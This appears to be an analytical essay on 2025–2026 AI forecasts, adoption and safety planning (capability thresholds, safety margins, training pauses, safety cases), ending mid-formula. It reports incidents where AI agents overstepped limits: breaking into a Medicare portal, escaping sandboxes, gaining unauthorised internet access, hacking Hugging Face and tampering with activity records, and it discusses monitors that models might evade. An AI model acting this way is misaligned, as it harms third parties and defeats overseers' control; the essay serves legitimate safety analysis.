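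Restricting a release also gains time only until another company has a similar model. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the April version of Mythos Preview on the AI Security Institute's smaller network.

### From users to organisations

Individuals take up AI quickly. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later. More than a billion people now use AI. Signing up takes a minute, is free and requires nobody's permission, so these numbers are weak evidence of how fast a hospital or a ministry will change.

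In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products, the decision to use them and their spread through the economy. They expect transformative effects to take decades, as they did with electricity, because different factors limit the speed of each step. They treat highly consequential tasks separately, because organisations and regulators have good reason to move slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. The essay sets out a worldview and does not try to answer every objection.

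Counting hours instead of users supports their distinction. In August 2024, nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of all working hours, according to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). Use has grown a lot since then, and spending may be a better guide to recent growth. Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue of about $105 billion last summer was only around a thousandth of world output.

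AI researchers also expect a long delay between ability and full use. In a large survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median estimates were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both dates are uncertain, since just rewording the question can move such answers by 10 to 15 years, but the 69-year gap between them is far larger.

Driverless cars show how the risk of serious errors slows deployment. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. By November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week, and its analysis of over 270 million miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. Yet on 11 November, California barred its cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo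 then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, as Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The regulator responded to a rare kind of failure despite Waymo's good average record, which shows that deployment can shrink even while the technology keeps improving.

Chinese open-weight models spread through American companies much faster. A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor among the users. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that firms choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. A firm that already has an AI product can replace the model inside it without retraining its customers or applying for a permit. The chairs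 want to restrict the models, so they have a reason to stress how far the models have spread, and a few prominent examples do not establish how common their use is.

This adoption is fast, but the abilities being adopted are not the newest, since the Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. The Financial Times article that Willison quotes similarly reports in its headline that Anthropic's best model "struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive". Many buyers want a model that is good enough at a low price, so they may take up a breakthrough only when a cheaper model can match it.

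### Whether companies can advance out of sight

Slow diffusion would give society time to prepare only if people could see what was coming. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, and Narayanan debated this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025). Cotra worried that companies would use AI almost entirely to speed up their own research and put only enough effort into products to keep investors interested. People outside the companies would then see little progress for a few years before facing very capable systems all at once.

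Narayanan thought this unlikely because AI has to learn much of what it needs inside real organisations doing real tasks. A shopping agent, for example, has to encounter unusual cases before it can handle them, and people are reluctant to let it practise with their money. Cotra replied that skills learned from games, code and internal use might transfer to such work, which would let companies avoid most of the slow learning in public. Narayanan agreed that such transfer would count against his view, and said the most convincing evidence would be a real-world skill developed almost entirely in a laboratory.

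They were also asking about different events. Narayanan was thinking of when AI would have changed most jobs, which depends on the slowest adopters. Cotra was thinking of the first very harmful use, which needs only one user who ignores the rules. So Narayanan could be right that the economy will take decades to change, even if Cotra is right that a disaster might come much sooner.

Cotra then asked what Narayanan would conclude if outsiders could see inside the companies and found AI working at the level of a team leader, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. Narayanan said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. He supported rules to make such information public, and added that progress would then come as less of a shock.

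Anthropic's figure of 26% suggests that AI was leading some research by August 2026, but it does not cover purchasing or money, and the company's own models produced it. Other evidence fits Cotra's picture less well. The companies sell products on a huge scale, and in early December Anthropic's strongest known internal model was only about three months of progress ahead of its best public one, so the public's view of AI ability was out of date by months rather than years. The year's breakthroughs have not settled the dispute about transfer, because most came in mathematics and code, where models can train without customers.

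Competition also limits the transparency they both wanted. Anthropic said it removed evidence from METR's assessment because the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia showed that an AI system can affect outsiders while it is still in internal use. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or other personal information.

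OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of past evaluation and training runs. The company took another 29 days to notify Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's response.

Tighter limits on the agent's access, or monitoring that raised an alarm at once, might have prevented the breach. More testing before public release would not have, because the agent was still internal. OpenAI took a long time to document the breach, which suggests that the company was running agents faster than it could check what they had done.

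The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI emailed its warning on 10 September to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

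## How forecasts compared with events

People who follow AI often describe the advances of 2025 and 2026 as unexpected. Steady exponential growth surprises anyone who expects equal yearly gains, so their surprise alone does not show that ability jumped. Forecasts that assumed exponential growth provide a better test. If those also predicted too little progress, ability either jumped or followed a steeper trend than the one the forecasters had extended.

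### The right shape with the wrong rate

CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a 2025 talk at MIT, extended METR's finding that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every seven months. On that trend, a model would complete a full day's work with 50% success in early 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have done so in February 2026, about a year early. METR first estimated that it could complete 14.5-hour tasks at that success rate (akimakimov, 2026, *AGI Progress Journal*) and later lowered the figure to about 12 hours, but the estimate is so uncertain that the model may have fallen short of a full day's work. The best models had certainly passed that mark by July, when they often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours, Rob Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

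The speaker correctly expected exponential growth but underestimated its rate, which is enough to explain this error. Going from a one-hour horizon to an eight-hour one takes three doublings, or 21 months if each takes seven months but only 12 if each takes four.

Opinions can also change abruptly while the trend stays the same. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they were a decade from working properly. Two months later, he compared them to a powerful alien tool. Wiblin points out that the ECI had been rising at the same fast rate since September 2024. He attributes the change in opinion to errors per step becoming rare enough for programmers to save time by handing whole projects to agents.

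### Eighteen months of forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from several groups with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

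| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
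| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Year in which AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | 2026 |

Todd made most of his forecasts in August 2025 for a panel called LEAP. He was more optimistic than most forecasters on both benchmarks, so their forecasts were even further off.

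He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged low scores. On an S-shaped curve like the ECI's, progress multiplies the odds of success. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the odds, so it represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, whereas a rise from 10% to 12% multiplies the odds by only 1.2.

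By the same arithmetic, the FrontierMath score rose about four times as fast as Todd forecast, and it started higher than he expected. He expected 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which would multiply the odds by about 69 in roughly four years. The actual rise from 40% to 94% multiplied them by about 23 in nine months. At that rate, a 69-fold increase takes about one year.

By the end of 2025, Todd had corrected both mistakes, and he reports that his later forecasts were more accurate. This is evidence that progress shifted to a faster trend in 2024 rather than making a series of new jumps, since people who accepted the faster trend were surprised less often. His six-hour forecast may still prove too low, because the 80% horizon would grow from three hours in April to 12 in December if it kept doubling every four months.

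AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of that kind by December 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such results in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and making original discoveries. He underestimated both how fast scores on the benchmark would rise and what a high score would mean for real mathematics.

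### AI 2027, first behind and then ahead

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how superhuman AI might arrive in 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later, so events could run behind the scenario and still match their median forecasts.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the predictions for 2025 in *AI 2027*, a scenario they had co-written. Their report, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this progression would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

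The average combines different results. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, while the scenario had predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the rate in a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but at 0.66 times the rate in the authors' published graph, which contained an error. The average also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Counting all 15 equally gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, which the authors consider less central.

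The authors also judged that AI was speeding up research less than predicted. Part of the shortfall came from a lower starting point. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, explained in a comment on the audit that a METR study had since led it to lower its estimate of how much AI helped programmers in early 2025. Its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025.

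Later evidence had raised the estimate of the overall pace to 70 to 90% of the scenario's by August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI's effect on the speed of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario.

They based this mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI's help alone had raised progress to 1.7 times the old rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance.

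The audit and the update can both be right because the audit averages many quantities over 2025, while the update concerns one quantity in autumn 2026. If they measured the same thing, progress would have had to speed up sharply. In February 2026, ten months after publication, 65% of the scenario's pace would have put AI 6.5 months into the scenario. In November, 19 months after publication, being five months ahead would have put it 24 months in. AI would have covered 17.5 months of the scenario in nine months, almost twice the scenario's pace, although the August figure was still below that pace.

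AI's effect on research may still have grown very quickly in 2026, since it was one of the quantities that lagged in the audit. But the methods also differ, because the earlier figure was the authors' estimate of how much AI helped people work, while the later one combines benchmark scores with METR's guess about the cause. At the low end of METR's range for overall progress, AI's help would bring the pace to only about 1.2 times the old rate. Tadepalli's lower estimate of AI's share would put the pace below about 1.45 times the old rate.

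### How the authors' dates moved

The authors' forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August he moved it to November 2027. For the April change, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cites new METR results, which led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four.

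Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon such a system would need from three years to one, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. On a trend that doubles every four months, this brings the date forward by about six months. Those six months reflect a changed judgement about what automation requires, not faster measured progress.

In the November update, all the forecasters thought that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. For the automated researcher, their main model gave a median arrival date of February 2027 when restricted to runs that matched the 1.7 figure, but extending the productivity gains reported by AI company staff gave mid-2028.

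Such forecasts can depend heavily on one uncertain number. According to a retrospective quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, an earlier forecast by Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, but Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 4 and the second by 243. The November update similarly depends on AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration, which outsiders cannot check.

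### Patel's change of mind

In June 2025, Patel argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, was not close. Patel saw the main obstacle as the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience on the job. On the Limitless Podcast, Patel gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040.

By 13 November 2026, the forecast timeline was much shorter. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel's main reason is that models solved a Millennium Prize problem. They did not show that they could ask deep new questions, but Patel thinks this limitation matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, but an AI company mainly wants to know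 whether a change makes training more efficient or the model better. It can benefit from thousands of small, well-defined improvements even if none leads to a new theory.

Patel also cites OpenAI's figures on its own researchers. Among the tenth of them who used AI most, daily coding-agent use rose from about $1,000 at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. These figures show how much work the researchers gave to agents, not how much they gained from it.

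Cindy Wu objected that the hard part is choosing a measure that a model cannot improve without making real progress. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) suggests several measures, including how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also reports a study of models' initial training on text from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data had contributed more than better network designs. Most of the data improvements came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can do without experts in other fields.

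Patel still thinks that poor learning ability limits today's models, and notes that GPT-6 cannot do a video editor's job. The new forecast assumes that automated research would remove such limits. If AI took over most AI research and the next year's models still could not do jobs like video editing, that would be strong evidence against the forecast. Models' poor record at judging untested research proposals is weaker evidence against it.

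### Erdil's longer forecast

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still expects full automation much later, with a median of 2040. In a discussion with Kokotajlo, recorded in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion within three years at 10 to 20%, because he considers the evidence too weak to justify a higher estimate. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

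Erdil's view has probably moved as well. A chapter of an April 2025 conversation with Patel is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades", or until about 2055. If AGI and full automation mean roughly the same thing here, the date moved about 15 years earlier in 19 months.

The best evidence against Erdil would be software progress that kept accelerating while the chips for experiments stayed the same. His predictions for 2027 are less useful for settling the dispute because Kokotajlo presumably expects at least as much progress by then. They include AI that can beat any game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

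Whether an intelligence explosion occurs before 2029 would provide only limited evidence about which forecaster to trust. Suppose someone trusts both equally and takes Kokotajlo's probability as 55% and the other forecaster's as 20%. The weight on Kokotajlo's view should then fall from 50% to 36% if no explosion occurs, and rise to 73% if one does.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Some well-known forecasts predicted milestones much too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by September, and only the forecast of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The failures include Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 also failed,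 although Claude was writing more than 90% of the code at Anthropic by September 2026. The site collects the "loudest" predictions, so its record is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

The date on which a forecast is checked also affects which errors can appear. In 2026, a forecast for 2054 can be shown to be too slow but not yet too fast. The same is true of most forecasts in Todd's table, because he scored them in October and their deadline was the end of December. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may still prove too high. Forecasts for 2025 are a fairer test because they could already have failed in either direction.

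| Forecast for 2025 | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, AI Digest survey | 88% | 81% | Too fast |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion, *AI 2027* | June | October | Too fast |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, *AI 2027* | $18 billion | about $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
| Combined revenue of leading AI companies, AI Digest survey | about half the actual figure | – | Too slow |
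| Share of work tasks done with AI, most forecasters in Todd's comparison | 4% | 5.7% | Too slow |

Some forecasts were too high and others too low, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a study of the AI Digest survey, found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. People who followed the field closely therefore had a fairly good idea of how its benchmarks would change in 2025. The larger surprises came in 2026, especially in mathematics.

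AI's progress on real work was often slower than forecast in 2026 as well. In Naam's comparison, for example, *AI 2027* greatly overestimated the length of tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and Google. But according to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

A forecast that appears to have failed can also come true within months. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* reviews an influential 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which gave a rough projection of $100 billion a year in AI revenue. In spring 2026, the reviewer judged revenue to be well behind this projection, with OpenAI at about $25 billion and Anthropic at $19 to 20 billion. By July, their combined revenue had reached $100 billion.

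## Safety planning when progress may jump

AI companies organise much of their safety work around capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards. These safeguards help only if they are ready when a model reaches the threshold, so a company has to estimate when that will happen and start work well before then. Many forecasts made in 2025 underestimated progress in 2026. A company that relied on one of them would have had its safeguards ready late, whether progress had jumped or followed a steeper trend.

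### Google DeepMind's continuity assumption

Google DeepMind has been unusually open about how much its safety plans rely on smooth progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that AI's general abilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably, without large jumps, as computing power, research effort and data increase. The assumption does not limit how fast abilities may rise from month to month.

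Suppose each doubling of the inputs adds 10 points to an index of AI ability. If the inputs double once a year, the index gains 10 points a year. If AI researchers then start to double the inputs every month, the index gains 120 points a year. A chart of the index over time would show an explosion, but a chart of the index against the number of doublings would show the same straight line as before.

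Several parts of the company's plan follow from this assumption. Researchers can try a safety method on today's models and fix its faults as abilities grow. They can prepare for abilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, and leave more powerful ones for later. They can also use trends to prepare in advance, for example by strengthening sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models run, before models can copy themselves out. Shah and colleagues say that adequate protection would require too many resources if ability could leap to any level at any time.

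This kind of planning can also fail when progress is continuous, if ability climbs so steeply that it becomes dangerous before the next test. Shah and colleagues therefore count a sufficiently drastic acceleration as a jump, but only when ability accelerates relative to the inputs. Faster progress that comes from AI doing more of the research does not count, because research effort is an input.

A safeguard that takes six months to build may not be ready in time if AI progress jumps. Shah and colleagues argue that AI will therefore have to speed up safety work too. Progress that was surprisingly fast in calendar time would then be ordinary relative to the amount of thinking that had gone into preparing for it. They expect AI to help safety and capability research about equally in the near future, because both involve running experiments and building datasets, but they consider the longer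 term hard to predict.

I would not put much weight on that expectation yet. Models have scored near chance at judging untested safety proposals, and some safeguards require more than research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

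The evidence that progress is continuous is stronger for broad abilities than for narrow ones. Shah and colleagues cite the rarity of large jumps in the history of technology, along with attempts to predict benchmark scores from smaller models. One study predicted average performance on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the final model's computation. Another was wrong by up to 20 percentage points when it extrapolated over a tenfold increase in computation. With an error that large, a model predicted to succeed 30% of the time could actually succeed 50% of the time.

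Safety planning does not require perfect predictability. Sudden improvements are tolerable if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. An improvement is too large if a model goes from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single step. By that standard, the change from no successes to complete success on the Zero Energy network was a warning, although it was only one task and OpenAI may have trained models in between that outsiders never saw. The jump at Claude Mythos Preview was more general but equivalent to only a few months of past progress. Neither jump was both large and general, the combination that would most damage safety planning.

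### How wide the safety margin has to be

Shah and colleagues write that less predictable gains require wider safety margins, but do not say how wide. A simple calculation gives a rough answer. Let $M$ be the margin, or how far below a dangerous level of ability a company starts to build safeguards. Suppose ability rises at a rate $v$, the company tests its models at intervals of $\tau$, and the safeguards take time $b$ to build.

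In the worst case, a model enters the margin just after a test. Nobody notices until the next test, by which time ability has risen by $v\tau$. It rises by another $vb$ while the company builds the safeguards. If a jump of up to $J$ points might occur at any time in between, the margin has to be

$$M=v(\tau+b)+J.$$

The following figures assume three months between tests and six months to build safeguards, for a total of nine months. The rates are in points per year on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

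| Case | Rate | Largest jump | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 15.5 | 0 | 11.6 |
| Old trend with a jump | 15.5 | 8 | 19.6 |
| Doubled rate | 31 | 0 | 23.3 |
| Doubled rate with a jump | 31 | 8 | 31.3 |

The rise from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was eight points, but two or three of those were ordinary progress, so using all eight slightly overstates the jump. Even so, a lasting doubling of the rate of progress widens the margin more than the jump does, by 11.6 points instead of 8.

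Whether a doubled rate of progress or a sudden jump adds more points depends on how long the company needs to test and build safeguards. At the old rate, 8 points take about 6.2 months, so the doubling adds more than the 8-point jump only if testing and building together take longer than that. If the company already has safeguards and only the three months between tests remain, the doubling adds just 3.9 points, and the jump is the greater concern.

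A company that underestimates the rate of progress can run out of time. Suppose it sets a margin of 11.6 points, which would last nine months at the expected rate, but the rate doubles on the day a model enters the margin. The model then reaches the dangerous level after four and a half months. If the next test comes after three months, the company has only six weeks left to do work that takes six months.

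Wide margins also mean starting work on safeguards early. Suppose a model became dangerous at a score of 179, about where Claude Fable 5.2 stands. With a margin of 23.3 points, that work would have had to begin at 156. Opus 4.6 was just below that score in February 2026, and Mythos Preview was above it in April. People would have had to pay for safeguards against a model that, by the old trend, was well over a year away.

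This is only an illustration, because no one knows at what score on a general index AI becomes dangerous. The danger comes from particular abilities, such as breaking into networks, which can improve faster or slower than the average. A safeguard may also provide too little protection even after it is built. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe the problem as a gap between AI's capability and society's capacity to control it, and concede that neither has an agreed scale. They also note that a widening gap does not by itself prove that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may still provide more protection than is needed.

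### Anthropic's threshold for acceleration

Since a faster trend uses up the margin, a company needs to notice the change early. Anthropic has a threshold for this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on when to strengthen safeguards. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 defines "dramatic acceleration" by two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
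2. The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Days later, METR suggested in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the warning was late. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra went further and concluded from METR's work that Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

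*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

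The estimates were too close to the threshold for any measurement to settle whether the company had crossed it. METR's later estimate of 1.9 was uncertain enough that the true figure could have been on either side. Mowshowitz notes that a system card had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more only six weeks earlier. Adding newer models raised the estimate, so it could have passed the threshold even if nothing at the company had changed that week.

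A threshold based on the speed of progress can only reveal a change after a delay, because speed has to be measured over time. If the rate doubles from 15.5 to 31 points a year, scores are only 1.3 points above the old trend after one month and 3.9 points after three. Ordinary differences between models could hide the first gap and perhaps the second. Nearly four months passed between the July models and METR's review. At the recent rate of 29 points a year, ability rises by about 9 points in that time, which is more than the whole step to Mythos Preview.

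The second condition can also exclude real dangers. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as attributing the gains in Mythos Preview to human research. If that is right, a similar jump would not count towards the threshold, even though the people building safeguards would lose just as much time. Tadepalli argues that extra chips for experiments explain more than half of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, the company could reasonably say it has not met the condition, even while its models improve twice as fast.

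Recognising a threshold late still has some use. This threshold is an early warning, and METR agreed that the danger itself remained low, so later models could still get stronger safeguards in time. Planners also learn that their measurements run months behind. The delay in recognising a change belongs in the formula's bracket with $\tau$ and $b$, and at 29 points a year, a four-month delay adds almost 10 points. But a company that recognises a threshold late has already lost that time, so it must either have the safeguards ready or stop and build them.

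Companies may not stop when a model crosses a threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects companies to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. If he is right, companies will decide based on how dangerous a model seems at the time, and the written threshold will mostly serve to prompt that discussion. Anthropic did revise its threshold for automated research between its two risk reports of 2026. The revision is not evidence of bad faith, since METR (2026) had criticised the earlier argument in May for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration.

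The tests behind the thresholds are also becoming less useful. A reading of the company's second report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had reached their ceiling. The Decoder reports that METR's ageing task suite could still distinguish a much stronger model from the existing ones. A saturated test can therefore still detect a very large jump, but it can't measure a moderate one.

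According to the same reading, Anthropic failed to notice an eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier, in this case a program that screens for dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. At 29 points a year, ability rises by nearly 27 points in eleven months. So a company can calculate its margin correctly, build the safeguard on time and still be unprotected because nobody checked that it was running.

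### Review before internal use

Commercial pressure to release quickly makes it risky to leave the main safety check until just before launch, when staff may already have used the model for months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before a model enters internal use. One limitation it lists is that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. OpenAI now requires reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

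Reviews at these points would have missed some of the year's worst incidents because they happened earlier. Chan and colleagues describe one that occurred while OpenAI was testing what its models could do. OpenAI gave a set of hacking tests to about 1,200 internal agents, which were isolated from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

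A jump makes this kind of accident more likely. Researchers choose a sandbox to suit the ability they expect, so a model that is much stronger than expected will be tested in a sandbox designed for a weaker one. The protection around a test therefore needs a margin too. It should be able to contain a model that exceeds the trend's prediction by the largest jump that planners take seriously.

Staged release works better against faults that appear only in use, because a company can stop before each wider group of users gets the model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports, for example, that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. It released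 a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later. This is decent evidence that a review can stop a release under commercial pressure, although outsiders cannot tell how much safer the successor is.

### OpenAI's pauses

Halting training is the only measure that changes $v$ directly. If a company halts training while it builds safeguards, its own models don't improve in that time, and the margin shrinks to $v\tau+J$. At the doubled rate in the table, the margin with a jump falls from 31.3 points to 15.8. This calculation assumes that only the company's own models matter, but rivals that keep training can still reach the dangerous level.

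In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*) reported that chief executive Sam Altman had discussed a joint pause with rival companies, though agreement looked difficult. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on its own from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the company's second pause in three months.

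The September pause gained very little time. It lasted eleven days, which at a rate of 29 points a year amounts to less than one point of progress. Building a safeguard that takes six months would require a pause about sixteen times as long. The pause was more useful as a deadline, because OpenAI had said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

By November, OpenAI was running its most advanced training without live internet access, and its strongest models were continually testing the containment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that the system stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A central control can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

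The halt system limits the damage after somebody notices trouble but, unlike the safety margin, does not give anyone more time to prepare. Because it depends on detection, a switch that acts in 35 seconds would have made little difference to the Medicare breach, which OpenAI took weeks to document. The automatic stop is therefore the more valuable part, if a stronger model cannot get around the monitoring. The attempted tampering in the Hugging Face case is a reason not to assume this.

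During the pause, OpenAI also proposed more demanding safety documentation. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for companies to produce structured documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The long-term aim is a safety case, which is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make them equally rigorous for AI, because each new level of ability brings new complications.

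How well a safety case holds up after a jump in capability depends on the argument behind it. Shah and colleagues distinguish cases based on inability, where developers argue that a model cannot do the harm, from cases based on stress tests, where they argue that safeguards would stop it. A case based on inability may become worthless as soon as a new training run adds the missing ability. A case based on stress tests lasts longer, but only if the testers attacked the safeguards with more skill than the current model has. Requiring a safety case before training continues at least moves the check to the stage when abilities change.

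### A limit based on prediction of text

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would move over time. As The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

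To compute perplexity, one gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For $N$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$,

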